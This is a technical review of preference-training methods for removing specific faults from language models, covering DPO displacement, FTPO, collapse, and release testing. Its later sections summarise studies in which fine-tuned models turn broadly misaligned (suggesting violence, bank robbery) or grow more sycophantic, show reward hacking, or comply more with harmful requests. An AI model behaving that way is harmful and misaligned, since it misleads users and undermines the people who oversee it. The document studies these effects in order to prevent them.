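Training has made "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended. But "Never" is a stronger form of "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes". In a real model, training also adjusts the unembeddings, which helps raise the preferred token's probability, so this displacement is not inevitable.

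For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts how much displacement a pair will cause, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $S^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred answer, and $S^-$ the same sum for the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \|S^+\|^2$$

The first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of $S^+$. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred answers lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into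 the other, barely predicted these shifts.

The evidence is mixed on whether minimal-edit pairs cause displacement. Their two sums nearly coincide, so their score is close to zero, which is higher than the score of two quite different answers whose sums have the same length. But edit distance did not predict displacement, so having few changed words is not a problem in itself. Razin and colleagues didn't test pairs built to remove one fault, so a team has to watch for displacement in its own training run.

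### When refusal training reduced refusals

The same researchers showed the effect of displacement in a realistic project, in which they tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between answers with the same label.

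DPO on these pairs had the opposite effect. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another moved probability towards answers that complied, much as training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" had moved it towards "Yes".

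Filtering the data solved the problem. Refusal rates rose when training used only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores on a version of CHES that corrects for length, since long rejected answers otherwise tend to score high. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

Keeping 5% of a set of 1,500 pairs would leave only 75. But most of the high-scoring pairs had two refusals or two non-refusals, which a detector can find without embeddings. A team removing one failure should therefore discard any pair in which both answers show the failure or neither does, except pairs it built to protect legitimate behaviour. It can then compute CHES for the rest in one pass of the data through the model and inspect the highest-scoring pairs.

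### What later work has added

Displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites about a dozen papers in which DPO lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), DPO on a 410-million-parameter model lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.90 and of rejected answers by 26.35, and raised that of the model's most likely output by 5.85.

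*Gradient-Gated DPO* follows Ren and Sutherland, who named this shift towards the most likely token the squeezing effect. It happens because, under the softmax function, a training step that lowers one token's probability raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. For example, if the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last is the rejected one, a single large step against it (step size 2, acting directly on the logits) raises the first token's probability to 0.87 and cuts the second's to 0.09. If the second token was the preferred answer, it has lost more than half its probability.

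When the rejected token is instead the model's most probable token, the same step lowers its probability from 0.70 to 0.48 and raises the probability of all three alternatives. This is another reason to use the model's own frequent failures as rejected answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* proposes weakening the push against a rejected answer once it has become very improbable.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to DPO's implied reward, which leaves out answers that are not in the pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also changes the probabilities of related answers in other pairs, which may make some preferred answers less likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that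 similar answers may contribute more than other pairs. It also notes that the harm occurs in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. A factual fault in a hospital summary is similar, because most replacements for "CT" would also be false.

The balance of the dataset matters too. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) used a synthetic task with three answers of known quality. When the data had 50 comparisons for one pair of answers and 5 for each of the other two pairs, DPO made the best answer the least likely. With 10 comparisons for each pair, it made the best answer the most likely. A dataset dominated by one version of a fault might cause a similar distortion, though nobody has shown this for a named fault in a full-sized model.

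### Anchoring the preferred answer

The most common remedy adds an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The setting λ controls how strongly the term rewards a more probable preferred answer. It separates the two cases that DPO treats alike. With λ at 0.1, a preferred answer that gains 1 lowers the total by 0.1, from 0.513 to 0.413. One that loses 2 raises it to 0.713, which is worse than the 0.693 at the start of training. (These totals leave out the SFT term's starting value, which is the same in both cases.)

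In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals further. Like ordinary SFT, the term also trains the model to imitate any faults left in the preferred answers, such as the references that GPT-4 missed in the radiology reports.

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred answer has lost probability. With $\Delta(y)$ as the change in an answer's log-probability, the loss is

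$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

If the preferred answer gains 1 and the rejected one loses 3, the penalty is zero and the loss stays at 0.513. If the preferred answer loses 2 and the rejected one loses 6, the gap is still 4, but a λ of 5 subtracts 10 from it, and the loss rises to 1.04. The penalty stops once the preferred answer is back to its starting probability, so it is less likely than an SFT term to teach the model faults that remain in the preferred answer.

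For minimal-edit pairs, this penalty can miss a drop in the edited words because it is computed over the whole answer. If the shared opening gains 1.5 and "X-ray" loses 1, the preferred answer gains 0.5 overall and the penalty is zero, even though the one word that matters has become less likely. Applying the penalty only to the edited words would fix this.

Neither method protects tasks that the pairs don't cover. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using DPO with an SFT term. The term seems to have worked, since the preferred answers kept roughly their original probability and at least 96% of the growth in the gap came from the rejected answers becoming less likely. But the model also had to sort questions into five categories by replying with only a label, and no pair included such a reply. Its accuracy on this task, averaged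 over eight runs, fell from 94% to 64%. Accuracy barely changed on another task that the pairs didn't cover, extracting three fields from a passage.

Yuan didn't run the same training without the SFT term, so we can't tell whether the term reduced or increased the damage. But the experiment shows that a model isn't necessarily safe to release just because the probability of the preferred answers stays steady.

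### Putting the weight on the offending words

Other losses change how much each token counts. Banerjee and colleagues' γ reduces the weight of unedited lines. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives extra weight to the tokens that differ between the answers, and *2D-DPO* (2024) sets a weight for each segment. *TD-DPO* (2026), which targets sycophancy in conversations about autism care, builds pairs that differ in a few key tokens and weights them differently from the shared tokens.

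When the two answers differ a lot, a program has to work out which words correspond. *GAW-PO* (2026) criticises a method that treats a rejected token as shared if a matching token appears anywhere in the preferred answer. Suppose a patient had a chest X-ray and a head CT, and the rejected summary wrongly says "A chest CT". The preferred summary correctly mentions the head CT, so the method would treat the wrong "CT" as shared and give it little weight. Minimal-edit pairs avoid this problem because a word-by-word comparison shows where the edit is.

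With weight γ on everything outside the edit, the gap in the first table becomes 2.9 + 0.4γ. Even at γ = 0, the loss measures a gap, so "X-ray" and "CT" could both lose probability to "MRI". The weights reduce how much training disturbs the rest of the answer, but the edited words still need an anchor.

A simpler way to ignore the later words is to cut both answers immediately after the edit, so that one ends in "A chest X-ray" and the other in "A chest CT". The team should leave out the end-of-answer token so that the model doesn't learn to stop there. *GAW-PO* describes a similar method for reasoning, Step-DPO, which finds the first wrong step in a solution and contrasts a correct and an incorrect continuation from that point. Finding the error is a large part of the work, but a team with minimal-edit pairs has already found it.

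Some theory supports the cut. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses a simplified model and finds that DPO behaves well when the answers differ only in their last token. When identical words follow the edit, the probabilities of those words tend to fall in both answers. But DPO failed badly in Razin and colleagues' experiment with "No" and "Never", which also differ only in their last token, so the guarantee doesn't extend to real models.

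### Final Token Preference Optimization

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which Paech and colleagues designed in October 2025 to remove clichés, narrows the comparison to a single token. Each training example is an unfinished answer that stops just before the unwanted phrase. The phrase's first token is rejected, and several plausible alternatives are preferred. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might begin "Elara", a name that Gemma-3-12B uses far too often, and the preferred tokens might begin "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

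The loss works directly on logits. Let z be a token's current logit, $z^{\text{ref}}$ its logit in the reference model, r the rejected token and C the set of preferred tokens. The first term pushes each preferred token c above the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\big(1 + e^{m - \Delta_c}\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}, \qquad \Delta_c = z_c - z_r$$

The weight $w_c$ is $(m - \Delta_c)/m$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. It reaches zero once the preferred token leads the rejected one by the margin $m$, which is 2 by default, and training then stops pushing the two apart. A lead of 2 makes the preferred token 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. In DPO, the push weakens as the lead grows but never reaches zero.

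The second term holds the preferred and rejected tokens, together the set T, near their original logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\big(|z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\ 0\big)^2$$

With τ at 0.5, these tokens can move by up to 0.5 without any penalty. The third term covers every other token in the vocabulary, the set N, and gives them no free movement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \big(z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}\big)^2$$

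The total is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}$ with the published settings.

The third term protects against widespread drift better than against one bad replacement, because it averages over the vocabulary. With 250,000 tokens, raising the logit of "MRI" by 3 adds only 0.000014 to the loss. In the hospital example, lowering the logit of "CT" by 3 would raise "MRI" from 5% to 12% even if every other logit stayed fixed, because the other tokens gain whatever probability "CT" loses. Raising several good alternatives at once leaves less of that probability for bad ones.

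### How FTPO compares with DPO

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with both losses on the same data, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned phrases. GPT-5 graded writing quality out of 100. The diversity score measures variety of vocabulary on a scale where the original model scores 100.

| Model | Suppression | Writing quality | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 100.0 | 0.590 | 0.888 |
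| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 | 0.559 | 0.876 |
| FTPO, 4,000 phrases | 90.2% | 67.3 | 97.7 | 0.565 | 0.880 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 | 0.592 | 0.889 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 | 0.541 | 0.847 |
| DPO, 4,000 phrases | 80.6% | 58.2 | 81.9 | 0.549 | 0.861 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 | 0.571 | 0.864 |

FTPO did better than DPO on every measure with every list, and DPO badly shrank the model's vocabulary with the longer lists. But with 2,000 phrases, FTPO's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, still fell from 0.590 to 0.559. It didn't fall at all with 8,000 phrases, so some of the difference may come from chance variation between training runs.

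The DPO models in this comparison also learned from single tokens, with one preferred token per example. The table therefore provides little evidence about DPO trained on whole answers, which is how most teams would use it. The table's β of 0.1 also made DPO look worse than it would have at a higher setting. In a separate test with 1,000 phrases, raising β to 1 kept the loss of quality below 1%. Suppression at that setting was 74.7%, compared with 94.4% for FTPO, so DPO left more than four times as many of the phrases.

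Results on other models were mixed. Mistral-Small reached 89% suppression with almost no change in its test scores. Llama-3.3-70B was prone to repetition and other damage during preference training, so the researchers trained only its final layer, which turns hidden embeddings into logits. Suppression then reached only 66%.

Switching off parts of the loss shows what each part does. These versions of Gemma all trained on the same 10,000 examples. The last three columns give average changes in logits.

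| Version | Suppression | Writing quality | Preferred | Rejected | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.5% | 67.9 | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
| Margin raised from 2 to 16 | 98.2% | 19.6 | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |
| No second term | 94.5% | 39.7 | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
| Second term eight times as strong | 55.9% | 69.7 | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |

With the margin at 16, the loss almost never stopped pushing, and the model's output degenerated into repeated single words. Yet this version had the highest suppression rate, so a team that measured only the target failure would have chosen it.

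Without the second term, the preferred tokens' logits fell almost as much as other tokens' logits. Since only differences between logits affect probabilities, the preferred tokens gained just 0.26 relative to the rest of the vocabulary, compared with 1.49 in the default version. Almost all of the training's effect was to push the rejected tokens down.

FTPO works well for removing clichés because almost any sensible alternative will do. For a false "unchanged" in a radiology report, the model's next choice might be "stable", which is just as false, so a person or model that can see the X-ray would have to check the preferred tokens first. FTPO also needs a fault that starts at an identifiable token. Loops do, which may be why Liquid AI had success with it.

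### Setting β

Published values of β are hard to compare because some losses average the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and others sum them. Yuan's value of 0.5 applies to the average. For a 200-token answer, that is equivalent to 0.0025 in the standard loss, which uses the sum.

For a minimal-edit pair, a rough calculation gives a starting point. Almost all of the gap comes from a few tokens, so the team can estimate how large it needs to be. Suppose the faulty word is now twice as likely as the correct one, and the team wants it to be a hundredth as likely. The odds have to change by a factor of 200, which is a gap of 5.3. At that gap, each pair's weight in the gradient, which starts at 0.5, would be as follows:

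| β | Weight at a gap of 5.3 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.005 |

With β at 0.1, the gradient is still large once the fault is corrected, so training will go further unless it is stopped. With β at 1, the gradient has almost vanished by then, and pairs that start out harder may never be corrected. This suggests trying about 0.5 first for minimal edits, with 0.1 and 1 for comparison. The suggestion rests only on a calculation, and nobody seems to have tested it on a specific fault. When the answers differ throughout, the gap between them adds up over many tokens, so a lower β makes more sense.

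### Learning rate and stopping point

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, varies even more between experiments. Banerjee and colleagues raised it gradually to a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷ over the first 300 steps, while Yuan used 5 × 10⁻⁵, 100 times as high, from the first step. Both trained low-rank adapters. By step 20, Yuan's model had already lost 8.6 points on the labelling task, and he suggests that the lack of a gradual start may be part of the cause. A cautious team would begin near the low end with a gradual start, then repeatedly triple the learning rate until the failure rate begins to fall.

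It is usually best to stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum. Paech and colleagues tracked preference accuracy, the share of examples in which the preferred token beats the rejected one, and stopped at 85% in their main runs. In another test, models trained with DPO maintained their writing quality only until preference accuracy reached about 40%, while those trained with FTPO could reach nearly 100% with little damage.

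Yuan tracked the margin, which is β times the gap. Accuracy on the labelling task fell most while the margin grew from 1 to 3, roughly between steps 27 and 90 of 180. It dropped from 82% to 59% and then recovered only slightly. A team that saved only the final model would have learned of the damage after training, with no earlier version to go back to.

However, a margin that is safe in one project may not be safe in another. Even with the same trained adapters, Yuan's average margin was 7.1 when the base model was compressed to 4 bits per weight, as in training, and 3.0 when it was uncompressed. A team should measure the margin in one format throughout and test the model in the format it will release.

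Four measurements at every saved checkpoint would catch most of these problems:

- the failure rate on validation inputs, which must be separate from the final test set
- the quality of the model's ordinary work, including any output format that the pairs don't cover
- the log-probability of the preferred answers, and of the edited words by themselves
- what the model now writes where it used to fail

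If the edited words are losing probability, the last check shows whether the displacement is harmless. It is harmless if the probability moves to paraphrases of the correct answer. If it moves to a new false statement, the team should stop and either add pairs that reject that statement or strengthen the anchor.

To choose between checkpoints, the team should first decide how large a drop in quality it will accept and discard any checkpoint with a larger one. From the rest, it can take the checkpoint with the lowest failure rate, or the earliest if several have rates too close to tell apart.

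### Matching the loss to the failure

DPO has dozens of variants, and general comparisons give little reason to start with an unusual one. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with standard DPO and 19 alternatives, including DPOP, five times each. None was significantly better than standard DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise found no consistent gain from four variants when models wrote product reviews.

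Li's result is weaker than it sounds. Scores varied so much between runs that a variant's 4.1-point lead was not statistically significant after correction for the 19 comparisons. The experiment also measured accuracy in mathematics, which a loss designed to protect the rest of an answer might not affect. Still, standard DPO is a sensible baseline, and a team that chooses a different loss should be able to name the problem it is meant to solve.

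The choices below follow from the mechanics and the experiments so far. Nobody has compared all of these losses on the same named fault.

| Kind of failure | Loss to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A stock phrase with many acceptable replacements | FTPO | Some models tolerate only light training |
| A loop that starts at an identifiable token | FTPO | The loop may start at a different token |
| One false word or number in a good answer | DPO cut after the edit, with a penalty if the correct word loses probability | Another false word takes its place |
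| A false sentence that the editor can only delete | Standard DPO with a moderate β | Shorter answers and missing findings |
| A fault throughout the answer, such as the wrong tone | Standard DPO with an SFT term | The preferred answers' other habits spread |
| Mistakes in JSON or fixed labels | DPO with an SFT term, or a term for uncertain shared tokens as in *TAB-PO* | Formats missing from the pairs break |
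| Any fault that the preferred answers still sometimes show | DPO or DPOP, without an SFT term | The model learns the faults that remain |

If the team has time for only one extra experiment, it should train standard DPO and its chosen alternative on the same pairs and compare them at a point where both suppress the failure equally. Otherwise, a loss could seem to preserve the rest of the answer better merely because it trains the model less.

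## Checking what else the training changed

The suppression rate measures only the target failure. A report generator that wrote nothing would score 100%, so the team also has to check everything else users depend on.

### The release test

The release test runs the starting model and the trained model on the same inputs and compares them in five ways.

| Part | What the team measures | Rule for release |
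|---|---|---|
| Target failure | Failure rate on ordinary inputs that played no part in training or in choosing a checkpoint | Below a rate fixed in advance |
| The job itself | Quality of whole answers, including length and format | Any loss is smaller than a fixed margin |
| Legitimate use | How often the model leaves out the suppressed wording when it would be correct | Same |
| Neighbouring faults | Other errors in the places where the model used to fail | Same |
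| General ability | Following instructions, and any skill that users need outside the main job | Same, perhaps with a wider margin |

Fresh cases should come from patients or documents that don't appear in the training pairs, because two X-rays of one patient are too alike to count as separate evidence.

Checking for neighbouring faults takes the most reading. Someone has to look at the places where the starting model failed and classify what the trained model writes there as a correct statement, an omission, a rewording of the same fault or a new error.

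Public tests of general ability are useful only as a rough check. A report generator does not need school mathematics, but a large drop in its mathematics score would suggest that the training had done broad damage.

### How much loss to accept

Training nearly always makes a few answers worse, so a rule that allowed no loss would block nearly every release. A non-inferiority test, also used in drug trials, checks whether the loss is small enough to accept. The team sets the largest acceptable loss, the margin δ, before it sees any results. The model passes only if the data rule out a loss as large as δ.

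Suppose both models answer the same N cases. The trained model gets b cases wrong that the starting model got right, and c cases right that the starting model got wrong. The estimated loss d and the upper limit U of its one-sided 95% confidence interval are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad U = d + 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/N}}{N}$$

The model passes if U is below δ. A model whose true loss is exactly δ would pass about one time in 20.

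In an invented example, a model that writes hospital summaries is tested with a margin of 2 percentage points. Of 1,000 summaries, 30 change from right to wrong after the training and 24 change from wrong to right. The estimated loss is 0.6 points and U is 1.8, which is below the margin, so the model passes. The table compares this result with three others, also invented. The p-values come from the usual test for a difference.

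| Cases | Became wrong | Became right | Estimated loss | p-value | Upper limit U | Passes at 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 2 | 12 points | 0.11 | 22 points | No |
| 200 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 points | 1.0 | 3.2 points | No |
| 1,000 | 30 | 24 | 0.6 points | 0.5 | 1.8 points | Yes |
| 10,000 | 300 | 200 | 1.0 points | Below 0.001 | 1.4 points | Yes |

With 50 cases, a team could truthfully report "no significant difference" about a model that seems to have lost 12 points and might have lost 22. The difference test assumes that the training did no harm, and a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption, so a team that tests fewer cases is more likely to pass. The 33 radiology studies had this problem, and so did the capability check that Chen and colleagues used. The last row shows the opposite, where a large test detects a real loss that is small enough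 to accept.

If the two models are equally good and disagree on 5% of cases, a test with a 2-point margin needs about 770 cases to give an 80% chance of passing. A 1-point margin needs about 3,100. But the model must pass all four parts of the release test that have a margin. If the parts are independent and each has an 80% chance, an equally good model passes all four 41% of the time. With about 1,350 cases per part at a 2-point margin, the chance of passing each part rises to 95%, and the chance of passing all four rises to 81%.

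The margin depends on how much harm the errors do, and no formula gives it, so the people affected by the errors should help set it. A hospital might accept two more clumsy sentences per hundred reports in exchange for 20 fewer false comparisons, but it would be unlikely to accept two more missed tumours. Serious errors therefore need a separate count with a much smaller margin.

### Asking for the suppressed words

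A model can stop making false comparisons by never comparing anything. To detect this, the team needs to test it on inputs for which a comparison is correct.

Paech and colleagues built a simple version of this test for their banned clichés, asking each model for a 500-word story that used a given banned phrase exactly three times. They consider a method ideal if it removes the phrase from ordinary writing but leaves it available when a prompt requires it. They tested their sampler, token banning, and models trained with FTPO and DPO. They report that their own methods can suppress over 90% of ordinary uses and still allow the phrase on request.

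A model can easily pass this test by copying the phrase from the prompt. A report generator has to decide from two images that the heart is unchanged, so its test should supply an earlier exam that makes "unchanged" the correct description, without using that word anywhere in the input.

Suppose the starting model makes the correct comparison for 160 of 200 such patients and the trained model does so for 110. The training has removed 31% of the correct comparisons, even if it suppressed the false ones well. The team would need more of the pairs that protect legitimate behaviour.

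### When a model ranks answers well but can't write

During training, a team usually watches the loss, the margin between preferred and rejected answers, and preference accuracy (the share of pairs the model ranks correctly). *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that can no longer write can still have nearly perfect preference accuracy, even on pairs held out of training.

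After training on 5,383 sets of four answers about driving, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be, Llama-2-7B put the best answer first in 99.5% of 600 new sets. But 96% of the text it wrote was degenerate, and almost all of that was the token "textt" repeated.

The cause lies in the hidden embedding, the list of numbers from which a model scores its next token. Li and colleagues measured how training changed this list at each position t of an answer, and split the change into two parts:

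$$\Delta h_t = \bar{b} + r_t$$

Here $\bar{b}$ is the average change over all positions, called the common-mode offset, and $r_t$ is the remainder at position t. The offset was nearly the same for every prompt, and similar for preferred and rejected answers. Because the model computes all its token scores from the hidden embedding, a shared shift raises the same few tokens everywhere.

Raising the probability of an irrelevant token lowers the probability of every word in a rejected answer. It lowers the preferred answer's probability by almost as much, and a ranking loss depends only on the difference between the two. In four runs that collapsed, the offset lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 for both kinds of answer but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7, so the loss did little to stop the offset from growing.

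The damage appears suddenly as the offset grows. Suppose the model's most likely next token leads "textt" by 25 logits. An offset that raises "textt" by 15 logits relative to that token has almost no visible effect, but one that raises it by 30 makes "textt" the most likely next token. Li and colleagues call this a vocabulary well. When they added the offset alone to an untrained copy of the model, the copy collapsed too, while random shifts of the same size had no similar effect. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed model's token scores cut its rate of degenerate answers on 60 prompts from 100% to 0%. This is strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse.

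Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed within six times the original training budget. Twelve developed a well on a single token. The other two, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". But they also count a run as collapsed if one token absorbs most of the displaced probability, even if the text has not broken down. Llama-3.1-8B is among the 14, although only 18% of its samples were degenerate.

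### Which losses cause the collapse

The result depends heavily on the loss. The main experiments used a ranking loss that averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens and has no reference model. With the chosen β, this loss keeps widening the gap until the preferred answer's average log-probability per token is about 42 higher. Standard DPO sums the log-probabilities, so the required gap applies to the whole answer rather than to the average token. SimPO, another loss that averages, falls in between. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B trained on general preference pairs. The last column shows how often a public reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

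| Loss | Training budget | Lead at which pressure nearly stops, per token | Degenerate samples | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | Usual | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO | Usual | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | Three times | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | Usual | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | Three times | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

A team that uses standard DPO on long answers therefore has little reason to expect this collapse. Minimal-edit pairs could be riskier, because one or two tokens may have to supply the whole lead of about 50 (at a β of 0.1). Li and colleagues didn't test such pairs. Paech and colleagues trained DPO models on single tokens with that β, and the models lost up to a quarter of their vocabulary diversity, but nobody seems to have checked whether an offset was responsible.

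The proposed remedy first centers the hidden embeddings of rejected answers by subtracting the offset before computing their part of the loss, so a growing offset no longer lowers that part. It then penalizes the offset's size, its effect on the vocabulary, or both. In four base models, at up to three times the original budget, the remedy prevented wells and kept accuracy on held-out pairs at 94% to 96%.

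The full remedy's advantage is less clear in the generated text. On Llama-2, adding only an SFT term left a well in place, but only 2% of samples were degenerate, compared with 6% to 12% under the full remedy. For a single fault, stopping standard DPO early looks like the simpler choice.

The study gives a good reason not to base a release on the loss, the margin or preference accuracy, which measure how the model scores supplied text rather than how well it writes. Across 17 training runs on Llama-2, those with higher accuracy on held-out pairs tended to have fewer wins according to the reward model, with a rank correlation of −0.78 (−1 would be a perfect reversal). The runs used different losses and budgets, so this doesn't show that better ranking causes worse writing.

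Counting repetition can also miss incoherent text. After training with SimPO at its usual budget, the model rarely repeated itself, but its answers had turned into strings of unrelated words, so the reward model scored the starting model's answers higher 93% of the time. At every checkpoint, the team should generate answers and read some of them. It can also compute their log-probability under the starting model, which will be unusually low for incoherent text.

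### Narrow training that changes unrelated behaviour

The side effects described so far are close to the fault or damage the model's writing. Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on subjects that are not in the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and found that it then suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

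In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions per field. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o was asked for ten quick ways to make money and listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. The researchers traced the change to a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters. Strengthening this pattern could make a normal model misbehave. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect of training on insecure code.

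The effect can be large in other models too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports misaligned answers to 27–35% of unrelated prompts after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 such datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They expressed each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase, from the starting rate to 100%. The average change ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to almost zero for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. When they trained on good answers to the same prompts, the change was near zero.

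One overall score can miss a change in a specific behaviour. In one study, models trained on insecure code scored zero on a common eight-question test of misalignment, but their rate of discriminatory answers had risen by 18% of the possible increase. A release test should therefore count each behaviour separately.

### Has preference training done the same?

These experiments taught models to give bad answers, mostly through SFT, whereas preference pairs that target a fault teach a model to avoid them. The harmless controls suggest that training towards correct answers is much safer. *Emergent Alignment* also reports that rejected answers were critical for keeping models aligned during other fine-tuning. Attempts with SFT alone failed, and the DPO examples added only about 3% to the training time.

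The clearest evidence that preference training can change other behavior is the rise in sycophancy during Olmo 3's DPO stage. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the model gave up correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before that stage and 32% afterwards. Six other preference losses raised the rate at least as much, while SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half the increase. Training on the pairs from the strong and weak models with the labels swapped lowered the rate to 0.6%.

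None of the pairs showed a model giving in to a user, and removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs barely helped. The model that wrote the preferred answers was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the one that wrote the rejected answers, and ordinary text evidently contained traces of this difference. A team therefore can't rule out this kind of side effect by reading its pairs.

This example shows that preference training can change unrelated behaviour, but it used general pairs written by two very different models. It doesn't show that pairs targeting one specific fault do the same. Minimal-edit pairs should carry much less of this hidden signal, since both answers come from the same source and differ in only a few words.

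### Fixes that make another fault worse

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied a different kind of repair. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to related inputs, such as a prompt with and without a misleading hint. They deliberately gave each model one fault, then applied seven versions of the training.

The version that matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19. The proposed explanation is that reward hacking took many unstable forms, which disappeared when the model had to be consistent. Sycophancy, on this account, was a stable habit that the models showed even without the hint, so consistency reinforced it. Across the methods compared, the rise in sycophancy was about 20 points in base Llama models and close to zero in instruction-tuned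 versions.

The reward hacking and the sycophancy were in separate models, so these figures don't show that fixing one fault caused the other. A further test, on a set of harmful requests, comes closer to showing such an effect. The models' average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani recommend testing for safety after such training as well as before.

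Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, observed a trade-off within a single model. They steered the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from false statements, with these results:

| Steering strength | Accuracy on questions that invite false answers | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
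| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

Some of the model's internal components affected both false statements and refusals, so changing one behavior also changed the other. Neither study used preference pairs, but preference training also changes weights that serve several purposes. Most of the damage in the table came above strength 2, which is another reason to stop at the weakest setting that fixes the fault.

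### Should a small domain model worry?

Small size alone doesn't protect a model from this kind of spread. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with very small adapters, and many domain-specific models began as general chat models whose other habits remain in the weights. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) found that misalignment spreads more readily between prompts that share a task, such as giving advice, than between those that share a subject. A domain-specific model may do only one task, so a bad habit learned from a few hundred pairs could affect everything it writes.

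The case against is stronger for most such models, because their pairs reward correct answers and the models receive few open questions. Askin and colleagues note that a request to summarise a passage leaves little room for a coherent but harmful answer, and the same should be true of transcribing a page. They also found that training on good answers from almost any task and subject largely reversed the spread. A report generator is much more likely to damage the format or omit findings than to give malicious answers, as the labelling task that broke in Yuan's experiment suggests.

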